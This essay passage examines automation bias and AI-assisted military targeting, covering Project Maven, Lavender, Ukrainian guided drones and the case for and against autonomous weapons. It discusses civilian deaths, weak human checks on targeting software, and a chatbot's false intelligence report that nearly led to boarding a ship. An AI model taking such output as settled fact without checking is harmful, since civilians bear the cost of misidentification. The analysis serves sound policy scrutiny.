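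An explanation can reduce aversion by giving people something to evaluate. An officer who knows which phone call or sighting led the software to a name can ask whether that evidence is good. The Israeli study reports more thoughtful evaluation as well as less aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful test would therefore include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and count how many people approved them.

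In a laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants deferred about equally to a life-sized humanoid robot and a projection of one. Online, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. Military software usually appears on an ordinary screen, which does not protect against overtrust.

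Training can make people more or less critical of software advice. It may have made the West Point cadets more discerning, but Patriot operators learned to trust a system that was poorly suited to the war they were in. The amount of training probably matters less than what operators learn about a system's errors and whether they practise disagreeing with it.

Some operators who defer to software may also defer to advice from any source. The cadets followed advice from people and software at similar rates, and the officer on the Vincennes trusted his colleagues' false reports over his own display. Having a human analyst make the recommendation instead of software would not by itself make an operator check it.

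### Long shifts, orders and hundreds of recommendations

These experiments don't show what an operator will do late in a shift, under orders, with hundreds of recommendations to review. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. In the longer simulations of drone work, students agreed with the software less and less often over two hours, but they were not following orders and no real lives were at risk.

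Short tests can also miss how a long record of accurate advice affects operators. The robot's advice about aircraft was right only half of the time, so its disagreement was a poor guide to the truth. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reports that people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 300 correct recommendations may be less likely to examine the next one than someone who has seen ten of mixed quality.

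The aircraft and robot experiments could understate how much a label influences what an operator sees, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Targeting software normally presents its recommendation first, so the operator may never form an independent opinion.

Refusing advice was easy for the participants, because no commander was waiting for a strike and no troops were asking for help. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves, which would cause the same errors even if the operator is unbiased. They suggest testing this in experiments with whole teams.

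The number of recommendations also puts pressure on operators. Shereshevsky gives a hypothetical example in which a human process finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. One officer reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, even without breaks. An officer who distrusts the software may not have time to check its evidence. An army could measure the effect by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong into long training exercises. It could then compare how many of them its operators catch at the start and end of a shift, with and without a commander pressing for a decision.

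## What happened when armies used the software

Operators in wartime face the orders, long shifts and heavy caseloads that experiments leave out. But armies rarely publish how often their software was right or how often operators overruled it. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, groups that count casualties, and officials who have an interest in defending the programmes.

### Project Maven's first users

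The Pentagon started Project Maven because it was recording more drone video than its analysts could watch. The Modern War Institute at West Point says the project first aimed to automate the processing of that video at a time when image analysts were scarce. Bateman and Manson mention five people who looked at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, special operations troops in Somalia gave up on Maven and later went back to it, but even then more than half of its detections were wrong. In 2018 Maven spread to over 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

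The number of sites shows that commanders wanted the software, but not that it worked. A large number of wrong detections may be tolerable if they only make an operator look again. To judge whether Maven helped, outsiders would need to know how many people analysts missed with and without it, and how many wrong detections led to a strike. These figures are hard to get because Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

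### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) divides the two periods at December 2017, when the software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

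| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which is 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike.

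It is less certain that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians. The share that harmed civilians rose from one in 7 of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in 5 of the later ones (about 31). If we treat the strikes as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so chance alone could explain the difference.

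Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they do not show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

The most important of these is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as the killing of three civilian men who had gone to work in their fields on 12 November 2017 (The Intercept, 2019). Maven was not yet in the country, so the "before" period also includes some strikes under the looser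 rules.

The faster tempo of strikes is also hard to interpret. Maven was supposed to find more targets, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. But commanders had just gained more freedom to attack and might have ordered those strikes anyway.

December 2017 is also only when the software arrived. The troops disconnected it at first, so some strikes in the "after" period were probably made without it. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. Shabibi therefore compares two periods, not strikes with and without the software.

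Finally, the counts depend on who reports a death and who is blamed for it. Airwars draws on official statements, news reports, photos, social media posts and leaked or released military documents (The Intercept, 2020). New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries may have carried out some strikes attributed to the United States. If local reporting improved after 2017, recorded deaths would rise even if actual deaths did not.

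The military's own figures are no more reliable. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put the number of civilians killed since 2007 at 91 to 167, while US forces had confirmed five. The Intercept (2019) suggested, based on an internal document and a former commander's remarks, that US Africa Command may have been counting every man of military age as a combatant. If so, its statistics would have omitted most false identifications, because a farmer killed by mistake would have been counted as a combatant.

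A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make that comparison, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, as Bot Mutiny notes. Africa Command also stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

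In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, publicly said that Maven had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. According to local reports, the strikes killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is unclear from Moore's statement whether Maven helped identify the target of the strike that killed him.

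### The van in Barisha

The clearest account of what a Maven detection led to concerns a raid in the Syrian village of Barisha. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book, Shabibi writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

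Shabibi identifies the vehicle as a van carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends home from work at an olive press. The strikes killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right hand.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the troops had to decide whether the people inside were a threat, and they had very little information. *Documents show flaws in Pentagon's claim that U.S. spared civilians* (Estrin, 2023) describes the military's reasoning, based on a redacted Pentagon review that NPR had sued to obtain. Combatants had fired on the troops, who fired back. The van then drove through the same spot and on towards soldiers further down the road. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of the van, then hit it when it kept going.

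The driver had almost no time to react. Photographs in the review suggest that the van travelled only 50 to 70 feet between the warning shots and the strike, which takes two or three seconds at 15 miles an hour. The pilot also thought he saw explosions from the van, a possible sign of weapons, and fired a rocket at the men as they fled. The review could not confirm what had caused the explosions.

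The Pentagon maintained that the men were enemy combatants. Larry Lewis, whose study of air strikes in Afghanistan compared drones with crewed aircraft, read the review for NPR and called the strike a misidentification. The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results.

Finding the van was still useful, because a vehicle heading towards soldiers during a raid could have been carrying a bomb. But if nobody had noticed the van, its passengers might have got home unhurt. Detecting more people and vehicles protects civilians only if whoever receives the alert can find out who they are or has time to wait. Barisha is a single case, and the account of Maven's part in it comes from Manson's reporting. The review, as Estrin describes it, attributes the decision to fire to the van's movements and does not mention software.

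### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Israeli system Lavender analyzed data about people instead of video. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members, such as their phone use and messaging groups, and looked for people with similar patterns.

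The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people as suspects. The army had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved it for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. The officers' examples of likely mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people given a phone that a militant had once used. Checking for a male voice would remove the women from the list but none of the men marked by mistake. Among men, the check has a d′ of zero because civilians pass it as easily as fighters, so a well-rested officer would do no better with it than an exhausted one.

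The Israeli military, however, told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

Later reporting contradicts parts of both accounts. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender did make predictions, in the form of a percentage score, but that the rules required a person to back up each one with other intelligence. The standard was two pieces of human-derived intelligence before the war and one after it began. A soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without any such confirmation. Probably neither the 20-second check nor the independent examination that the military described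 was the practice everywhere.

None of these accounts includes a count of the people the army killed because Lavender had wrongly marked them. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts the army's claim that AI makes its strikes more precise with the number of civilians killed, but does not treat AI as the only cause. The officers who spoke to +972 said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and often bombed these militants at home. The military denied having a policy of killing people in their homes. If the officers were right, many civilians would have died even if Lavender had never marked the wrong man.

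### Maven Smart System in Ukraine and Iran

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to find Russian forces for Ukraine to attack. The corps passed on what it called "points of interest", a term that avoided saying that Americans were choosing targets. Each point included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location, and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. Kraus writes that the corps shared 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

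On that busiest day, the corps shared a target every five and a half minutes on average, around the clock. An officer quoted in Manson's book described approving the algorithm's recommendations in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be automation bias, or the officer may have been looking at a row of tanks that were easy to identify. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the recommendations were wrong and how many of those the officer accepted. Kraus reports how many targets the corps shared, but not these figures.

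The numbers rose much further in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Bateman and Manson, US Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had hit 7,800 by the time of their interview in March. Hudson writes in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but this is not the time anyone spent on each, because many people worked on them in parallel.

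"Supported" could mean, for example, that Maven found a missile launcher on a satellite image, or that it displayed a building planners had chosen years before. Manson says that large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, sped up the work that leads to a decision but did not find targets in images. The speed may not have come mainly from software, because a large force with a long list of targets can strike many of them in a day without it. A count of targets hit also includes mistakes, so the first day's total would include the school in Minab.

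Software also produced a false identification in the same war, though not from drone video, and people caught it. That spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

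The error came from an AI chatbot. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked it about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. CNN did not name the chatbot, and the accounts do not connect it with Maven.

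The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A raw answer from a chatbot might have made readers suspicious, but a report in the usual format looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the evidence, so everyone who received it could believe that somebody else had checked it. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the intelligence itself, which the night officer in Kandahar never did before the Uruzgan strike. They had time because a ship moves slowly and boarding one takes preparation, but a crew that received an equally false report about a moving car might not have time to check it.

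One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The evidence comes from four anonymous people, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN also found that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

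### Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to the target

In Ukraine, software has taken over a much narrower task, and its effect is easier to measure. The pilot of a first-person-view drone often loses the picture just before impact, because the drone drops behind trees or hills that block its radio signal, or flies into jamming. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The drone's computer then looks for the same shape in each frame of video and steers to keep it in the centre until the drone hits, even if the radio link fails. Because a person has selected the target, the drone counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

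Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If each drone's chance of hitting matches these rates, the average number of drones needed for one hit would fall from 5–10 to fewer than 2.

The improvement may be smaller than this suggests. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% reached them. Against that baseline, guidance would make a drone about two to four times as likely to hit, instead of roughly four to eight times. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Pilots may also save their guided drones for targets the software can follow easily.

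Even so, a large improvement is plausible because the software removes a well-understood cause of failure. It should also help tired pilots, whose slow reactions matter most in the last seconds of a manual attack.

The hit rate, however, doesn't show whether the pilot chose the right target. In a hypothetical 100 launches, pilots might mark a military target 95 times and a civilian car five times, and the hit rate would count a strike on either as a hit.

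| | Hit rate of 15% | Hit rate of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Military targets hit | about 14 | about 71 |
| Civilian cars hit | fewer than 1 | about 4 |
| Share of hits that are on civilian cars | 5% | 5% |

With guidance, a drone is as likely to hit a wrongly chosen target as a rightly chosen one. An army that used guidance to launch fewer drones while hitting the same number of military targets would hit no more civilian cars than before. But only better identification can reduce the 5%.

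Guidance could slightly improve identification if a pilot who no longer has to steer spends the last seconds looking at the target and can still call off the attack. Jamming takes away that chance. When the link fails, a manually flown drone usually misses, whatever its target, but a guided drone keeps going after the pilot has lost the picture, so nobody can stop it if children get out of the car.

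## The argument for letting software decide, and the objections

The guided drones in Ukraine only finish an attack that a pilot has started. Some engineers and lawyers argue that software should also choose the target, because it could kill fewer civilians by mistake than people do. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Operators make errors that training cannot eliminate.
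2. Software can make fewer errors on the same task.
3. A tired person who supervises the software adds little.
4. Whoever makes fewer errors should decide.

If all four are true, an army should let software select and attack targets without waiting for an operator's consent.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known defence of this idea in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger. It could carry better sensors, combine information from more sources, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. It also need not suffer from scenario fulfillment, which Arkin thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

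Some of these advantages come from distance rather than autonomy. A Reaper crew in Nevada is in no danger either, so it can also wait and look again. Much of Arkin's evidence concerns troops on the ground. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. The survey is weak evidence of how often a drone operator mistakes a shovel for a rifle. The Uruzgan strike showed that scenario fulfillment is more relevant to drone crews.

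In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin limits his claim to narrow, well-defined situations. He expects progress to be slow and supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards.

### Comparing software with the operators on shift

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. He discusses a soldier who meets children playing with realistic toy guns. A calm person might see from their mother's frightened face that this is a game, but Heller asks us to imagine a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently watched a friend die, and could easily shoot the children.

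In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller propose a fair way to compare machines with soldiers. Researchers would list the judgements a task requires, measure how well both make each one, and estimate how much both could improve. To spare a civilian truck, for example, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. Camera images may be enough for the first three judgements, but a tarpaulin could hide the load.

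For a drone strike, this means comparing software with the crew on shift at 4 a.m., giving both the same video and the same time to decide. The comparison must also include real conditions, such as snow and decoys. The crew should have its usual help from analysts and lawyers, since the proposal is to replace the decision of a crew that has that help.

The comparison should also include a rested crew, because operators' exhaustion results from a staffing shortage, which can be changed. If software beats tired crews but not rested ones, hiring more people might save more civilians than automation would.

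The legal scholar Marta Bo objects that nobody can make such comparisons without good statistics on human targeting errors. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that psychologists have studied such errors in experiments and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of data gives the rate at which drone crews misidentify people. Heller also says that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. By his own standard, the missing figures count against using such a weapon.

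### Errors that training leaves behind

Good evidence supports the first premise. Trabucco and Heller note that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that US forces lost. They also cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Training has limits because, as Heller points out, an exercise cannot make soldiers fear death as they would in combat.

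In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic accuse him of treating soldiers as beyond improvement. Heller answers that they offer no evidence that anyone can remove these biases in combat. But an army can reduce the effects of a bias without removing it. Civilian casualties in Afghanistan fell after commanders tightened the rules for air strikes, and commanders can shorten shifts without changing human psychology.

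The premise therefore holds, but only in the sense that some errors will remain. That is enough for the argument, which next depends on whether software would make fewer.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Whether software makes fewer errors depends on how much of the decision it takes over. The laws of war make three main demands on an attacker:

- Distinction: attack only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects.
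- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precaution: take constant care to spare civilians, and do everything feasible to verify the target.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted that machines could ever meet the first demand. As Trabucco and Heller summarise his reasons, sensors could detect that something was a person but not much more, no definition of a civilian was precise enough to turn into code, and common sense was probably too hard to compute.

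Newer software has weakened some of these objections more than others. Software now learns from examples, so it does not need a definition in code, but someone still has to label the examples correctly. Models that combine images and language can use far more context than older programs, but public tests do not show whether they can judge a stranger's behaviour on drone video.

Heller's main reply is that distinction often doesn't require understanding people. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and a soldier shows he is surrendering by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued in 2012 that judging intentions can require understanding emotions, which machines lack. Heller answers that a drone's camera rarely shows enough of a person for the operator to read emotions either.

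This reply works for tanks and uniformed troops, but less well for the man digging at the roadside, who wears no uniform and is a lawful target only if he is taking part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to rule out autonomous attacks on people for this reason. It argues that protecting civilians and the wounded requires people to make legal judgements about intent and cause in each attack. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, and expects machines to outperform soldiers in the air and at sea long before they do in cities, if they ever do there.

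Defenders of autonomy also tend to conflate hitting the chosen target with choosing the right one. Heller expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer bystanders because they will hit their targets more precisely. But a laser-guided missile from a Reaper already hits what the crew aims at. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) points out that weapons able to land within metres of any chosen point have not solved misidentification.

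Proportionality is harder to automate than recognition. Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how far a blast will reach, but it is much harder to calculate how many civilian lives a bridge or a commander is worth. Heller replies that human officers have no reliable method for this either. He is right, but that does not show that software should choose the number. Israeli officers described a limit in Gaza of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. A program could have applied that limit without arithmetical mistakes, and the limit would have been just as objectionable.

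The duty of precaution can count for or against automation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that uses AI to speed up its attacks cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for not verifying targets. Heller argues that if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would, the same duty would require an army to use it. Arkin makes a similar moral argument and notes that Human Rights Watch has called for precision-guided weapons in cities. These arguments could all be correct, because each depends on which method protects more civilians.

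Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides target verification into three tasks: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. In the case of the man at the roadside, someone must decide whether laying bombs makes a person a target, whether this man is laying one, and whether the figure now in the crosshairs is still him. Software that tracks him very well between video frames solves only part of the third task.

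Another objection, from Human Rights Watch, is that armies are using systems before anyone has established how they behave, and so are testing them in battle. Heller replies that training cannot prepare soldiers for every situation either, and that a machine can be trained in many more situations than a person can. This is an advantage only if the training resembles the war, and the Air Force's "confidently wrong" program had been trained on the wrong pictures.

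### What a tired supervisor still contributes

The third premise draws on evidence that people supervise software badly, but an imperfect check may still be worth having. After a night without sleep, the sonar operators Smith and colleagues tested rejected 77% of the software's wrong detections and 19% of its right ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 recommended strikes, assuming for illustration that operators would check human targets as well as they checked sonar images.

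| Software is right | Wrongful strikes prevented | Lawful strikes blocked | Blocked for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 77 | 171 | about 2 |
| 99% of the time | about 8 | 188 | about 24 |
| 99.9% of the time | fewer than 1 | 190 | about 250 |

As the software improves, the check blocks more valid strikes for each wrongful one it prevents, even though the operator is no worse at it. When the software is right 99% of the time, an army should keep the check if it considers one wrongful strike worse than 24 blocked valid ones. A blocked strike may also only be delayed. A Reaper can circle while somebody takes another look, but a ship's gun has to fire at an incoming missile immediately, so automatic missile defence is easier to justify than an automatic attack on a parked car.

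Critics of autonomy use the same evidence to argue for better human supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that people rubber-stamp decisions when they have too little time, but argues that they should be guaranteed more. The group also points out that jamming, the best military reason for autonomy, cuts off the person who could stop a mistaken attack. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, the Red Cross lawyer Wen Zhou (2024) warns that complex decision-support systems make it harder for people to exercise judgement. If poor working conditions cause poor supervision, an army can improve those conditions before it automates the decision.

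The third premise is therefore too strong. It describes hurried or inattentive supervision of very accurate software, which does not show that a rested operator with time to check would add little, especially one with information the software lacks.

### One fault in every drone

Even if software has a lower average error rate, its errors may do more harm because they occur together. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a day, and each crew independently has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong target. The army can expect about five wrongful strikes a day, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million.

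Now suppose software is wrong only 1% of the time on 19 days out of 20. On the other day something unfamiliar, such as the first snow, makes it wrong half the time. Its average error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%

This is lower than the crews' 5%, so by the fourth premise the software should decide. Yet on the bad day it would make about 50 wrongful strikes. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that errors like these can spread faster than people catch them.

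Once someone has found a fault that all the drones share, engineers could update every drone overnight, whereas retraining a thousand operators takes months. But finding the fault may also take months, because armies are slow to learn whom they have killed, and an autonomous drone may have no operator to notice that something looks odd. People also make shared errors, since many crews can follow the same bad rule and an old database entry can mislead everyone who reads it. The difference is therefore one of degree, but an army should know how bad the software's worst failure could be before relying on its average performance.

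### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

A lower error rate can also lead to more deaths if the number of strikes rises. For example, if operators carry out 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong target, there are 10 wrongful strikes. If software then lets the army carry out 500 strikes and only 4% hit the wrong target, there are 20.

Wrongful strikes increase if the total number of strikes grows by a factor greater than the old error rate divided by the new one. Here that ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, so an army that used to carry out 100 strikes would make more wrongful strikes once it carried out more than 250. If it still carried out only 100, the software would reduce wrongful strikes from 10 to 4.

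A defender of automation could reply that the 480 correct strikes might shorten the war or replace something worse, such as shelling a whole district. A lower error rate does not show that they will. After Maven reached Somalia, recorded civilian deaths rose mainly because there were more strikes.

Lawful strikes also kill civilians. If the correct strikes in the example killed one bystander for every two strikes, the toll from correct strikes alone would rise from 45 to 240. Each of these strikes might satisfy the rule of proportionality, because the rule applies to each attack separately and does not limit the total.

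Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that this weakens a restraint the law has tacitly relied on. As Shereshevsky explains, the law permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to. Armies have left many targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they had a limited ability to find and attack them all. Software removes much of that limit. In Shereshevsky's hypothetical example, an army finds 50 targets a day, which is more than 180 times as many in a year as it found before.

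Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls the result "mass precision", in which destruction may be faster and more widespread but no smaller. Keeping an operator in the process does not solve this. Opinio Juris' *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), a commentary on the Israeli target-suggestion system Gospel, argues that a human presence is little comfort if the people involved have abandoned restraint. An officer can carefully approve every lawful strike on a list and still take part in destruction on a scale no army could previously manage.

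Shereshevsky says that the argument is theoretical. An army fighting a hated enemy in a city might destroy nearly as much without the software. He and Shany suggest presuming a strike illegal if software helped plan it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would restore some restraint but could encourage the other side to hide among civilians.

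A related worry is that autonomous weapons will make wars more likely, because they let a state kill without risking its own soldiers. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that remotely controlled drones already do this. The objection therefore applies to drones in general, and autonomy adds to it mainly because a shortage of crews would no longer limit drone use.

### Who is responsible when nobody chose the target

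Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds within ten square kilometres over the next hour, and the drone destroys an ambulance. The commander did not choose the ambulance, the programmer knew nothing of the mission, and punishing the drone would be pointless. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that perhaps neither the humans nor the machine are responsible in such a case. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

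Arkin replies that a machine is not a moral agent, so a person must always answer for its use, whether a commander, a soldier, a policymaker or a scientist. Pacholska argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that the state is responsible for what its weapons do. State responsibility could secure compensation for victims' families even when no individual is guilty of a crime, but it would not necessarily give any one officer a strong reason to be careful.

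The responsibility gap also exists when people choose the target, as they did in Kabul, where the official review found no violation of the law. Automation could widen the gap by leaving fewer human decisions for a court to examine. But software can record exactly what it detected and which threshold it used, and that record might be more reliable than a tired crew's memory. An army can also partly settle responsibility in advance by naming the person who must answer for the area, the time limit and the kinds of target.

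The Red Cross has a more fundamental objection to the commander's order, arguing that a person's intention should be directly linked to the result of an attack. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows the general type of target, the area and the period, but not which object it will strike, or exactly where or when.

Heller replies that militaries have long used weapons of this kind. Since the early 1960s, helicopter crews have been able to release a Mark 46 torpedo that seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers also fire at suspected positions to make a hidden enemy reveal himself. The Red Cross's principle would therefore condemn more than autonomous weapons. But submarines rarely carry civilians, so these examples do not show that an equally general order is acceptable on a road full of farmers.

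### Whether being killed by a machine is a separate wrong

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey distinguishes whether autonomous weapons can obey the law from whether anyone should use them even if they can. Some critics object to their use on grounds of dignity. They argue that a machine does not understand what a human life is, so it treats the person it kills as an object. The philosopher Peter Asaro bases his objection on justice, which he thinks depends on human reason. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes him: "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

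Heller answers that much of modern war already kills people this way. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. American drone crews have carried out "signature strikes", attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identities nobody knew. The victim of a missile also cannot tell whether a person or a program selected the target. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts those practices, but a critic could consistently condemn them too.

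Heller's more serious charge is that banning a weapon that would kill fewer civilians means accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have often claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. He also concedes, in a passage Heller quotes, that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them.

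Shany and Shereshevsky raise the objection while granting that machines might follow the law better than people. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require them to. They cite George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he held his fire at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man was visibly "a fellow-creature". An autonomous weapon would have fired, and the law would have allowed it.

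An army could program a weapon to spare some lawful targets, such as soldiers who pose no immediate threat. Shany and Shereshevsky would probably not accept this as a substitute, because they value a person's freedom to change course at the last moment for unforeseen reasons. Heller objects that the same freedom lets soldiers act on anger and prejudice, and that sparing a lawful target can have bad consequences later.

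It is unclear how much mercy a drone crew would show. The crew in Uruzgan used its discretion to explain away evidence of children. But automation would remove the possibility of mercy unless someone had programmed it in. This loss would not show up in an error rate, because sparing a lawful target counts as a missed opportunity. Readers who value the freedom to show mercy for its own sake have a reason to reject the fourth premise, however accurate the software becomes.

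### Detection, recommendation and attack

The argument largely succeeds for detection. Software can find people whom operators overlook during long watches, and a false alert need only lead to a second look. The duty to verify targets is a reason to use such software wherever tests show it finds civilians the crew would miss, and the dignity objection does not apply to drawing a box round a child on a video feed. An army still has to prevent operators from treating every new detection as a new target.

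Using software to recommend targets needs a stronger justification than using it to locate them, because the software must also judge whether a person is a fighter. Accuracy at recognising trucks does not show that it can do this. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between advice and an autonomous attack, since a person can still refuse the advice. However, their argument about restraint applies fully to software that only recommends targets. Accurate recommendations could protect civilians if the army used them to choose its strikes more carefully, but not if it used them mainly to carry out as many strikes as possible.

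The argument justifies autonomous attack only where recognising an object nearly settles whether it is a lawful target, civilians are unlikely to be present, and waiting for a person would be dangerous. An incoming missile meets all three conditions, and a submarine in a war zone may. A tank in an empty desert could meet the first two, but the decision can often wait. The man digging at the roadside meets none of them if a Reaper can keep watching him. In his case, the second premise remains unproven, and crew fatigue is a reason to bring in another crew.

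## Ways to divide the decision between operator and software

An army can use software without handing it the whole decision, though each way of doing so relieves one human weakness and tends to create another. Software can search for targets while people identify them, or give a second opinion after a person has judged a target. It can delay a strike, or take over more of the work when a crew is tired. A commander can also let a weapon attack by itself within set limits.

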